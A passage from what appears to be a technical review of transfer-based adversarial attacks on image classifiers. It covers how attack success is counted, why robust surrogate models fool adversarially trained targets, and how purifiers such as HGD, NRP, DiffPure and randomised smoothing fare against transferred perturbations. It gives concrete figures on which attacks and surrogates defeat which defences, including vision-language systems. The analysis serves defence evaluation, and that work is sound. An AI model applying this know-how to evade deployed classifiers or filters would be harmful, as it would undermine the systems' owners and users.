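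| Any error after the attack | 40/100 = 40% | 36/100 = 36% |
| New errors, out of all images | 5/100 = 5% | 16/100 = 16% |
| New errors, out of images first classified correctly | 5/65 = 7.7% | 16/80 = 20% |

If every error counts, the robust classifier looks easier to fool. Either count of new errors shows that it resisted the attack much better.

Counting every misclassification is right for an operator who wants to know how often the system will be wrong. It is a poor measure of an attack because it includes mistakes the classifier would make without the attack. This problem is worse for robust models, which usually misclassify more clean images than standard models do.

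If $r$ is the error rate under attack and $e$ the error rate on the same images before it, the share of correctly classified images that the attack fooled is

$$s = \frac{r - e}{1 - e}$$

provided that the attack corrects no errors. If it corrected 3 of the robust classifier's 35 errors, the final total of 40 would include 8 new errors instead of 5, and $s$ should be 12.3% instead of 7.7%. An evaluator who keeps the result for each image can count the new errors directly and avoid this problem.

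Papers in this field use several of these counts. Awad and colleagues report the target's accuracy, which is 100% minus the first count. Wang, Zheng and colleagues remove ordinary errors by keeping only images that every model classifies correctly.

Djilani and colleagues define success in a fourth way, as any change in the target's prediction. This includes changing one wrong label to another, or to the right one. Their results do not seem to follow this definition, however, since AutoAttack's 43.84% success rate on the robust ResNet-50 is consistent with counting only new errors on images the model had classified correctly.

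### The adversarially trained target in the 2026 benchmark

How successes are counted matters most for the survey of transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues, because it tested more attacks on an adversarially trained target than any other study discussed here. The target comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter's work on a fast form of adversarial training. The survey reports that I-FGSM, the basic iterated attack, succeeded on this target 39.7% of the time, using images crafted on a standard ResNet-50 with a perturbation size of 16/255. The same attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on VGG-16 and less often on the other standard targets. Taken at face value, these figures mean that adversarial training made the network easier to fool.

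The survey's formula counts every image that the target labels incorrectly, including those it got wrong before the attack. The survey does not give the target's clean accuracy, but its other results allow an estimate. Among the survey's attacks that aim for any wrong label, the weakest against this target was a generator called ADA, which left an error rate of 38.4%. If ADA caused few new errors and corrected few old ones, the target's error rate on clean images is close to that figure. Such a rate is plausible for an adversarially trained network, since the robust ResNet-50 that Awad and colleagues trained gets 39.4% of clean ImageNet validation images wrong, and the one on RobustBench about 36%.

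The narrow spread of the results also suggests that the adversarially trained network has a high error rate even without an attack. LTP, another generator, raised VGG-16's error rate to 99.8% but this network's to only 41.1%. Attacks whose error rates differed by more than 60 points on VGG-16 differed by one or two points on this network, as would happen if most of its errors had nothing to do with the attack.

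The ordinary error rate is 38.4%, so only 1.3 of the 39.7 percentage points for I-FGSM are new errors. The table applies the formula for $s$ to several attacks.

| Attack | Reported on VGG-16 | Reported on the adversarially trained target | Estimated share of correct images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 39.7% | 2% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 40.6% | 4% |
| LTP | 99.8% | 41.1% | 4% |
| P2FA | 97.9% | 43.9% | 9% |
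| MEF | 95.3% | 47.6% | 15% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 70.8% | 53% |

The low estimates are uncertain. If the ordinary error rate were 36%, I-FGSM would have fooled about 6% of the correctly classified images instead of 2%, and ordinary errors would still make up nine-tenths of its reported success. The estimate for OPS would rise only from 37% to 39%.

The correction makes the weak attacks look weaker relative to the strong ones. OPS has about one and a half times the reported success of I-FGSM, but it probably fooled the target on more than ten times as many images that the target had classified correctly. DRA did better still, but it doesn't use a standard model as the surrogate. It fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data.

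Adversarial training does not stop every attack from a standard surrogate at 16/255. At 4/255, OPS from a standard ResNet-50 fooled only 2.2% of images on the robust ResNet-50 that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested. That network had different adversarial training, so the difference in perturbation size probably explains much of the gap between 2.2% and 37%, but not necessarily all of it.

Targeted attacks provide a check on these estimates because an ordinary error seldom produces the one label that the attacker chose from a thousand classes. In the survey, L2T, which learns which image transformations to use, made VGG-16 give the chosen label on 80.5% of images and the adversarially trained network on 0.2%. Every other targeted attack succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against that network, except OPS, which reached 45.2%. The OPS figure is suspect because the attack reached only 19.7%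 on VGG-16, and it should not count as evidence until someone repeats the test.

The survey ranks attacks partly by their average success rate over 13 models, but this average also includes results that don't reflect transfer. The surrogate itself contributes 7.7 points to I-FGSM's average of 27.7%. The adversarially trained target contributes another three points, nearly all from images it misclassifies even without an attack.

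### Robust surrogates against standard targets

Studies disagree on whether robust or standard surrogates work better against standard targets, and differences in perturbation size and in how successes are counted might explain why. Awad et al. found robust surrogates somewhat better at a perturbation size of 16/255, while Djilani et al. and Fenaux et al. found them much worse at 4/255.

The way successes are counted cannot explain why the studies disagree. Within each study, attacks from both kinds of surrogate were tested on the same standard targets, so the targets' errors on unperturbed images were the same for both and cancel out in the comparison. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, perturbations from robust surrogates fooled the targets on about 66% of the images that the targets had originally classified correctly, compared with about 58% for perturbations from standard surrogates.

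Perturbation budget has a large effect on this kind of transfer, and the cleanest evidence comes from systems that answer questions about images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations on three systems with robust visual encoders and tested them on a system with CLIP, a standard encoder. They used the same attack, number of steps and step size at both budgets. Success was between 0.8% and 2.4% at 4/255, and between 28.2% and 31.0% at 16/255. White-box success on the CLIP system rose only from 35.0% to 39.6%, so the larger budget had not made that system much easier to fool directly. Transfer from CLIP to the robust encoders stayed below 1% at both budgets.

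Image classifiers show a similar jump. At 4/255, PGD perturbations from a robust ResNet-50 fooled a standard ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images. At 16/255, PGD perturbations from a robust Swin-B fooled standard classifiers on an average of 78.5% of images, or 72.8% without the standard Swin-B, on which the rate was 95.6%. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette experiment, which kept the surrogates and targets the same, the advantage of adversarially trained surrogates over standard ones also grew, from about 5 points at 4/255 to 31 points at 8/255.

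A larger perturbation budget therefore favours robust surrogates, but even at a fixed budget, changing the attack can reverse which kind of surrogate does better. The table shows Wang, Zheng and colleagues' results on standard targets.

| Attack and budget | From a standard ResNet-50 | From a robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 2.8% | 5.6% (ResNet-50) |
| MEF, 4/255 | 8.6% | 6.4% (ResNet-50) |
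| OPS, 4/255 | 14.3% | 2.2% (ResNet-50) |
| PGD, 16/255 | 6.2% | 72.8% (Swin-B) |

At 4/255, the robust surrogate did better with PGD and worse with OPS. The two columns use different targets, so small differences mean little, but the OPS difference is too large to ignore. At 16/255, an attacker with a standard surrogate could also do better than the robust Swin-B by choosing another attack and architecture. OPS perturbations from a standard ConvNeXt-B fooled the other three standard models on 95.5% of images on average. The 78.5% for PGD stands out mainly because plain PGD transfers so poorly from a standard ResNet-50.

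The studies also trained their robust surrogates with different perturbation limits. Awad and colleagues used about half the limit of the leaderboard models, so their surrogates were probably closer to the slightly robust ones that Springer and colleagues found most useful against standard targets. Still, a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 3.0, well above the limit that worked best against convolutional targets.

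Similar architecture may have favoured the standard surrogate in the experiment by Djilani and colleagues, which used a WideResNet as its single surrogate and a ResNet-50 as its only undefended target. Awad and colleagues found that attacks transfer unusually well from standard models to closely related ones, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, and most of the pairs they tested were less closely related.

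The results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the perturbation budget is probably a major cause of the difference. Measuring how much it explains would require running PGD and a strong transfer attack on the same set of surrogates and targets, changing only the budget. If budget is the main cause, the robust surrogates should do worse than the standard ones at 4/255 and better at larger budgets.

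### What a usable report has to state

A success rate on a secured model is hard to interpret without the following details:

- **The budget of the attack and of the defence.** A model trained at 4/255 and attacked at 16/255 has not failed at what it was trained to do. Results at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would let readers compare the test with both kinds of paper.
- **The error rate before the attack, on the same images.** The report should also say which errors count as successes and whether the evaluator removed any images beforehand.
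- **White-box success on the target at the same budget.** Readers need it to calculate normalised transfer success.
- **The surrogate's training and exact weights.** The evaluator should try at least one robust surrogate and report how well each attack works on the surrogate itself.
- **The attack and its settings.** These include the number and size of the steps, and whether the attack aims for a chosen label or any wrong one.
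- **The number of images.** With 500 images, a success rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two points either way.

An architecture's name is not enough to identify a model. In the survey, OPS perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fooled a Swin transformer on 96.3% of images at 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the survey's code at the same budget, also from a standard ResNet-50, and fooled a Swin-B on 67.2%. Mistakes on clean images cannot explain the difference. If the survey's Swin had misclassified 15% of clean images, excluding those images would lower the 96.3% figure by less than a point. The two studies may have used different sizes of Swin or different weights for the ResNet-50. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that newer standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones.

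They also recommend saving the perturbed images as ordinary files before testing them, since a real attacker would have to submit a file. Rounding to whole pixel levels can shift a value by up to half a level, which is an eighth of the budget at 4/255 but a thirty-second at 16/255. A test that skips this rounding is therefore more likely to overstate success at the smaller budget.

At a perturbation size of 16/255, ten steps of I-FGSM on a standard ResNet-50 raised the error rate of the survey's adversarially trained target on 1,000 images from about 38% to 39.7%.

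## Why robustness changes what transfers

Standard surrogates seldom fool adversarially trained networks, while robust surrogates fool them several times as often. To a first approximation, these rates depend on how steeply the target's loss rises as the pixels change and how well the surrogate's gradient predicts the direction of that rise.

### Gradient size and alignment

One FGSM step on a surrogate with gradient $g_s$ raises the loss of a target with gradient $g_t$ by about

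$$\Delta L \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s) \;=\; \varepsilon\, \|g_t\|_1\, a, \qquad a = \frac{g_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\|g_t\|_1}$$

The size $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of the target's gradient. The alignment $a$ is the share of this sum that comes from pixel values where the surrogate gives the same sign as the target's gradient, minus the share where it gives the opposite sign. In a white-box attack, $a = 1$.

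Suppose an image had only three pixel values and the target's gradient was (5, −2, 1), whose absolute values sum to 8. A surrogate gradient with all positive entries gets the first and third signs right and the second wrong. Its perturbation raises the loss by 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 for each unit of ε, half of what a white-box attack would achieve, so $a$ is 0.5.

Adversarial training works directly on the size. To first order, the worst-case loss within the budget is $L + \varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so a network that minimises it is also learning to keep its gradient small. Nothing in the formula makes the gradients of two robust networks agree. These made-up numbers show what would happen if they did:

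| Surrogate and target | Size of the target's gradient | Alignment | Rise in loss per unit of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Standard to robust | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Robust to robust | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The robust target is safer overall. Even attacks from the robust surrogate raise its loss by only 1.2, while attacks from the standard surrogate raise the standard target's loss by 4. But the robust surrogate raises the robust target's loss six times as much as the standard surrogate does, and 60% as much as a white-box attack would.

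The damage falls by a factor of twenty from the first row to the second. A factor of four comes from the smaller gradient, which no choice of surrogate can change. The remaining factor of five comes from poor alignment, which an attacker can recover fully by using a robust surrogate.

A rise in loss does not always produce a wrong label. If most images are far from a decision boundary, a transfer attack that achieves 60% of the white-box rise in loss may cause far fewer than 60% as many misclassifications as the white-box attack. Normalised transfer success, which averaged 0.18 between the robust ImageNet models that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested, therefore does not estimate $a$.

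The formula also predicts that, between a standard and a robust model, attacks transfer better from robust to standard. If the alignment is 0.1 in both directions, the robust surrogate raises the standard target's loss by 0.8, four times as much as the standard surrogate raises the robust target's. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran seven attacks in both directions between a standard and a robust ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Success averaged 4.1% from robust to standard and 1.2% from standard to robust. White-box PGD fooled the standard network on 100% of images and the robust one on 32.2%. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives about 0.04 in both directions. This is consistent with the target's vulnerability causing most of the difference, though the standard network's ratio is hard to interpret because white-box success cannot exceed 100%.

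### Evidence from small classifiers

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives a version of this formula for perturbations of limited overall length. In this version, the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient itself instead of its signs, and the alignment becomes the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

A third quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point changes after retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. An attack moves the input towards a peak in the surrogate's loss. If retraining shifts the peaks, the target probably has no peak in the same place.

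One of their experiments used classifiers that distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits, using support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, random forests and small neural networks. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training. A second experiment used Android malware detectors, which the attacker tried to evade by adding features to malicious apps.

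For every type of classifier with a usable gradient, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. When the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, transferred attacks caused errors closer to those caused by white-box attacks, as the formula predicts. Attacks from surrogates with less variable losses transferred better, even when those surrogates had only a fifth of the training data.

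Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between classifiers of the same type. Their weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable. Comparing gradient sizes between a ResNet and a Swin transformer could mislead in the same way.

None of their classifiers was adversarially trained. They advise attackers to prefer strongly regularised surrogates. Someone who extended that advice to ImageNet might choose a robust leaderboard model for every target, which would usually be a mistake against a standard target at 4/255. A robust surrogate may have a more stable loss, but its gradient can still point in the wrong direction for that target.

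### Gradient similarity between ImageNet models

To measure alignment, Djilani and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels on every surrogate and every target for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. For each surrogate-target pair, they averaged the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over the images. Robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with standard ones, even when the robust surrogate had a very different architecture and size from the target.

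This is the pattern in the last two rows of the made-up table, and it rules out a shared architecture as the only reason that robust surrogates work better. But cosine is not quite the right measure for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Suppose both gradients have a first entry of 10, and the other ten entries are all 1 in the surrogate's gradient and all −1 in the target's. The cosine is 90/110, or 0.82, because the first entry dominates. The attack changes all eleven values by the same amount, so the ten wrong signs cancel the gain from the first entry and $a$ is zero.

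Real gradients are unlikely to be so lopsided. Still, anyone predicting the effect of a sign-based attack could compute $a$ from the same two gradients.

### Adversarial sensitivity maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared models with what they call adversarial sensitivity maps, which discard the exact size of each gradient entry. For two classifiers, the method works as follows:

1. Compute each classifier's loss gradient on the same image, which gives one number per pixel value.
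2. Replace every number whose absolute value is at most 0.00001 with 0. Replace the remaining positive numbers with +1 and the negative ones with −1.
3. Take the cosine between the two maps, or 0 if either map is empty.
4. Average the result over 100 images that every model classifies correctly.

Because the maps contain only three values, the cosine in the third step reduces to a count:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{\sqrt{n_1\, n_2}}$$

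Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of non-zero entries in the two maps, $n_{\text{same}}$ is the number of places where both maps are non-zero with the same sign, and $n_{\text{opposite}}$ is the number where both are non-zero with opposite signs. Suppose one map has 90,000 non-zero entries and the other has 40,000. If they have the same sign in 21,000 places and opposite signs in 9,000, the similarity is 12,000/60,000, or 0.2.

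Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared four standard and four robust classifiers. Similarity was near zero for pairs that included a standard model, but positive for every pair of robust models. Normalised transfer success under PGD at 4/255 followed the same pattern. The maps of standard models looked like noise, while those of robust models concentrated on the object in the photograph.

Sensitivity to the same parts of a photograph could not by itself produce the positive similarity between robust models' gradients. If the gradients' signs were unrelated, pixels where they matched would roughly cancel pixels where they differed, and the similarity would be close to zero. The signs must also tend to match, so that the same change to a pixel, brighter or darker, raises the loss of both models.

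The maps mainly prevent a few very large entries from dominating the comparison, which is useful because the attack also ignores the size of each entry. One reason Wang, Zheng and colleagues give for using the maps is that an ordinary cosine treats all pixels as active contributors, although robust models ignore many of them. This reason is less convincing because entries near zero already contribute almost nothing to an ordinary cosine.

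The fixed threshold is a possible weakness. Adversarial training shrinks gradients, so the same threshold removes more of a robust model's map than of a standard model's. Repeating the comparison but keeping, say, the largest fifth of each model's entries would show how much the result depends on the threshold.

The near-zero similarity between standard models is also lower than the 0.5 in the made-up example. These four models have different architectures, and plain PGD from the standard ResNet-50 seldom fooled the other three. Alignment is probably higher between more similar networks.

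### Robust and non-robust features

Gradient measurements show that robust models agree with one another, and a theory that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 offers one explanation. According to this theory, a classifier learns two kinds of features. Robust features are patterns that people can see, such as the shape of a fin. Non-robust features are patterns that correlate with the correct label but are too faint for people to notice. A small perturbation can reverse a non-robust feature, which is how adversarial examples work on standard models.

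Adversarial training makes non-robust features useless because the training attack reverses them in every batch. A perturbation that changes only these features should therefore have little effect on a robust target. An attack on a robust surrogate has to weaken robust features instead. This is difficult within a small budget, but other robust models rely on similar features, so the attack's effects are more likely to transfer. Djilani and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training as securing the blind spots of standard models, so that an attack on a robust surrogate must exploit blind spots that are still unprotected.

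A simpler theory would need only one set of shared features. Suppose every network's gradient combines a part that all networks have in common with a private part unrelated to anyone else's, and adversarial training merely removes more of the private part. Let the common part account for a proportion $p$ of the length of a standard model's gradient and $q$ of a robust model's. The cosines would then be

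$$\text{standard–standard: } p^2, \qquad \text{mixed: } pq, \qquad \text{robust–robust: } q^2$$

With $q$ larger than $p$, a robust surrogate would be the better choice against every target, including standard ones.

Attack results often contradict this. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks from the standard surrogate did far more damage to the wide standard network, and attacks from the robust surrogate did far more to the wide robust one. Two partly separate sets of features can explain both results, but a single common part cannot, because the first result would require $p$ to be larger than $q$ and the second would require the opposite.

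The evidence is weaker for plain PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet, where a robust surrogate fooled a standard network about twice as often as a standard surrogate fooled other standard networks. The simpler theory could explain this gap, although the targets differed. It could also explain the sensitivity maps, since a very small $p$ would put both the standard and the mixed pairs near zero.

Those maps are also hard to explain with the feature theory. If standard models learn the same non-robust features from the same photographs, their gradients should agree somewhat. Perhaps the data contain so many faint patterns that each architecture learns a different subset.

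### Whether robust networks learn the same representation

In 2022, Haydn Jones and colleagues extended the idea of shared features by proposing that adversarially robust networks trained for the same task learn very similar internal representations, whatever their architecture, random starting point or training settings. Their experiments used convolutional networks on ImageNet. If the proposal were right, an attacker could use any public robust model trained for the same task as a substitute for a private one.

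*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) retested that relation with more datasets and more similarity measures. Its ImageNet networks were trained with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 3. The paper compared the outputs of the networks' penultimate layers, which the final layer turns into a label.

On ImageNet, all four measures showed that representations became more similar as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four showed a significant trend for ordinary photographs.

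The results were more consistent when Klabunde and colleagues tested which features the networks used. They took a photograph and a second image from a different class, then adjusted the second image until one network's penultimate layer responded to it almost as it did to the photograph. The adjusted image contains the features of the photograph that this network uses, but not the other features that normally accompany them. A network that relies on different features will therefore respond to it differently. On all three datasets, more robust networks had more similar responses to these images.

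The images also offer some visual support for the feature theory. When Klabunde and colleagues altered an image so that a standard network responded as if it were a different photograph, the image looked almost unchanged. With robust networks, recognisable parts of that photograph appeared in the altered image. For one picture of a fish, these were mainly its fins and texture, not the dark background.

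*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found a related pattern in networks' invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a network's internal response the same. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks shared most of their invariances despite their different architectures. The overlap was smaller between a standard and an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training also increased the overlap in every layer between a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100. This is indirect evidence that a robust surrogate could remain useful against a private classifier with different categories.

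Klabunde and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks, despite their similar representations, agreed less often on how to classify ordinary photographs as their robustness increased. The disagreement seems to arise in the final layer. When the researchers replaced that layer in their most robust networks and trained the new one on ordinary ImageNet photographs for 30 epochs, the modified networks agreed with one another more than either the original robust networks or the standard ones did, but they were less accurate and lost some robustness.

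This matters for transferred attacks because the gradient depends on both parts of the network. By the chain rule,

$$g = J^{\top} v$$

where $J$ describes how the penultimate layer responds to each pixel value, and $v$ how the loss responds to that layer. Two robust networks that rely on the same features may have similar versions of $J$, but if their final layers differ, so will $v$. The same perturbation could then disturb both representations in much the same way and change only one network's label. This may be one reason that transfer between robust models is well below white-box success, though Klabunde and colleagues compared representations and predictions, not transferred attacks.

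### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall of transfer from increasingly robust surrogates to smoother losses and less similar gradients. They support this with a lower bound on the probability that a perturbation fools both models. For a strong attack and a given target, the bound has the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; C - k\sqrt{1-S}$$

where $S$ is the lowest gradient similarity between the two models on any image. A smoother surrogate raises $C$. A less accurate surrogate, or one that the attack often fails to fool, lowers it.

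The bound gives the direction of each effect but little information about its size. Under the conditions that Zhang and colleagues describe, $k$ is roughly $\sqrt{2}$. $C$ is at most 1, since it bounds a probability when the gradients match perfectly. The right-hand side is therefore positive only if $S$ is above about 0.5, even on the image where the models agree least. The gradients of independently trained networks seldom come close to that level of similarity, so the bound usually guarantees nothing.

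Their experiments provide better evidence that both effects matter. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of the correct label, made surrogates smoother but reduced gradient similarity, and attacks transferred less well. With the mildest setting, the success rate against a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 79.9% to 47.5%.

Smoothness did not determine the ranking of the better surrogates either. Zhang and colleagues compared sharpness-aware minimisation with input gradient regularisation, which adds the length of the pixel gradient to the training loss. Input gradient regularisation gave smoother networks, but on CIFAR-10, attacks from surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation transferred better in 23 of 24 comparisons. On ImageNette, they transferred worse in 21 of 24.

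Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces similarity to standard models because it changes the training images. Natural photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images, and many perturbed photographs lie outside it. A network trained on a different mixture of images should have different gradients, and a larger perturbation budget during training should increase the difference. Other changes to the training data had the expected effect. Mixing images, pasting in patches and softening the labels all reduced similarity to standard models, and stronger changes generally reduced it more. Blanking out part of the image, which leaves the label unchanged, had the smallest effect.

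Another of their measurements suggests that the altered images only partly explain why adversarially trained networks agree. Among networks with the same architecture, adversarially trained ones aligned especially well with networks trained only on ordinary photographs, with a direct penalty on their pixel gradients. To first order, adversarial training also penalizes the gradient, so keeping gradients small may be enough to make networks agree, even if they never see a perturbed image. If so, a defender could not avoid shared weaknesses by replacing adversarial training with a gradient penalty.

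### Where the first-order account fails

The formula assumes that the loss rises in a straight line. If $\sigma$ is the greatest curvature of the target's loss in any direction and the image has $d$ pixel values, the next term in the approximation can be as large as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\, d\, \varepsilon^2$$

Increasing the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 makes the linear term four times as large and the curvature term sixteen times as large. Curvature also matters at smaller budgets when the surrogate is poorly aligned, because the linear term is smaller. The formula should therefore work best for white-box attacks on smooth, robust networks at small budgets, and worst for transferred attacks on standard networks at 16/255.

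The sensitivity maps are also limited because they compare gradients only at the clean image, and the gradient there determines only the first step of a many-step attack. Two models whose gradients differ at the clean image may have similar gradients at later steps. The maps show almost no similarity between standard models, yet OPS perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 fooled the other standard models on most images at 16/255.

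Averaging gradients over many transformed copies of the image, as OPS does, may align the surrogate's gradient more closely with the target's. Suppose each model's gradient has a common part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, so that the cosine between the two gradients is 0.1. If the private part varies independently from copy to copy, averaging nine copies on the surrogate reduces its private part to length 1 and raises the cosine to 0.22. A robust surrogate's gradient may have a smaller private part to begin with, which would help explain why OPS transferred no better than PGD between robust models at 4/255.

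The formula fails when the target's gradients are masked. For thermometer encoding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, it wrongly predicts that no small perturbation can raise the loss. After one-step adversarial training, perturbations computed from a surrogate's gradient can raise the target's loss more than those computed from the target's own gradient, which should be impossible under the formula. Low alignment with a surrogate is therefore evidence of protection only if strong white-box tests have already ruled out masking.

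Even where the approximation holds, most of the evidence is correlational. Adversarial training changes gradient size, alignment, smoothness and accuracy together, so comparing standard and robust models cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The sensitivity maps cover only four robust classifiers, and the same research group trained two of those. The features that robust models learn may cause both their similar gradients and their shared adversarial examples. If so, changing the gradients alone might not stop the transfer.

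A few experiments have deliberately changed gradient alignment, but each also changed something else. Zimmer and Karame tried low learning rates, which reduced both gradient similarity and the success of transferred attacks but also lowered accuracy on clean images. Sitawarin and colleagues used penalties to push a network's gradients away from those of public models. This gave some protection, but it also smoothed the network's loss surface.

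## Whether the findings hold for purifiers, denoisers and randomised defences

Adversarial training changes a classifier's weights, whereas purifiers and denoisers change the image before it reaches the classifier. Randomised defences add noise or random transformations. The classifier behind these defences is often a standard one, so a transferred perturbation can succeed if enough of it remains after the image is processed.

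### What each defence does to a perturbation

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image-processing tools. A mean filter replaces each pixel value with the average of its neighbourhood. Suppose a perturbation moves the values up and down by 4 levels in a checkerboard pattern. In a window of five by five pixels, 13 values go one way and 12 the other, so the average moves by only 0.16 of a level (4/25). If the perturbation raises the whole window by 4 levels, the filter removes none of it. JPEG compression is similarly weak against broad perturbations, because it stores broad patterns more precisely than fine ones.

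Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. If there are eight levels, they are about 36 apart, and a shift of 4 leaves roughly eight in nine rounded values unchanged and moves the rest by 36, so the average shift over a large enough region is still about 4. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) found that JPEG, bit-depth reduction, Gaussian filtering and random resizing with padding all did poorly against transferred attacks and also lowered accuracy on clean images.

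A denoiser is a neural network that learns to undo perturbations. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which won the defence contest at NIPS 2017, trains on pairs of clean and perturbed images. Small errors left in the pixels can grow as they pass through the classifier's layers, so its designers compared features instead of pixels:

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| h(D(x^{adv})) - h(x) \big\|_1$$

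Here $D$ is the denoiser and $h$ is the output of one of the classifier's late layers. The neural representation purifier (NRP) also learns to bring the features of perturbed images back to those of clean ones, but it is trained without labels.

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the label that wins the vote. Owners usually train the classifier on noisy images too. The method comes with a guarantee. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies receive the winning label, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

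$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and $p$ = 0.99, $R$ is about 1.2. A perturbation that moves every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 16/255 has a length of about 24, so the guarantee does not cover the usual transfer attack.

DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to turn noise into pictures step by step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, first add noise to the attacked image $x_a$:

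$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the result goes to the unmodified classifier. The time $t^*$ sets α and therefore the amount of noise. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the object in the photograph.

At a typical ImageNet setting, $t^*$ = 0.15, DiffPure adds noise with a standard deviation of about 59 pixel levels and shrinks a perturbation of 16 levels to 14. The noise therefore largely hides the perturbation at any single pixel. But averaging over a patch of ten by ten pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 6 levels, while a perturbation that moves the whole patch in one direction still shifts its average by 14. Smooth, broad perturbations should therefore survive DiffPure better than fine-grained ones, as they survive a filter.

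Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images never move further apart as the noise grows. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original. Because that bound includes the full length of the perturbation, it limits the harm that purification can add but does not guarantee that purification removes any of the perturbation.

### The four defences in the 2026 benchmark

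Wang, Ge and colleagues tested HGD, smoothing, NRP and DiffPure with a budget of 16/255. Most of their attacks used a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives error rates for eight attacks. TIM blurs the gradients, LTP and DSVA train networks to generate the perturbations, and DRA fine-tunes its surrogate.

| Attack | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
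| MI-FGSM | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| DIM | 42.0% | 28.8% | 58.3% | 19.9% |
| TIM | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| LTP | 97.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| DSVA | 72.7% | 33.2% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| DRA | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| OPS | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

HGD has the lowest error rate of the four under I-FGSM and the highest under OPS. Smoothing has the lowest error rate under OPS. Its 26.2% under I-FGSM is probably almost all error that would occur without an attack, since many weak attacks give nearly the same figure. DiffPure seems to stop I-FGSM almost completely, but it fails on about nine images in ten under OPS, which, like I-FGSM, starts from a single standard model.

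The ranking of the attacks changes from one defence to the next. DIM does better than TIM against HGD, but TIM does better against DiffPure, which would make sense if blurring the gradient produces broader patterns that survive the added noise. LTP is nearly perfect against HGD but weak against DiffPure. DSVA is three times as successful against DiffPure as against NRP. CWA, which used four surrogates, reached 96.0% on NRP but only 16.9% on DiffPure. The classifier behind NRP may resemble one of those surrogates, which would explain part of the gap. An evaluator who runs only the attack that is strongest on standard models could therefore rank these defences in almost any order.

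Targeted attacks separate HGD from the other defences more clearly, and ordinary classification errors hardly affect how often these attacks succeed. L2T made HGD return the attacker's chosen label on 86.8% of images, compared with 79.4% for the undefended Inception v3, so HGD offers almost no protection against a good transferred attack. L2T succeeded on 2.9% of images against DiffPure, 2.7% against NRP and none against smoothing.

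Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, tested the same kinds of defence with deliberately smooth perturbations. They encoded each image with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion and altered the compressed code instead of the pixels. The decoder turns small changes in the code into broad changes in the picture. With a standard ResNet-50 as the source model, the attack succeeded against HGD on 91.3% of images, NRP on 77.3%, smoothing on 64.1% and DiffPure on 63.9%. The best of the seven other attacks they ran reached 35.5% on DiffPure.

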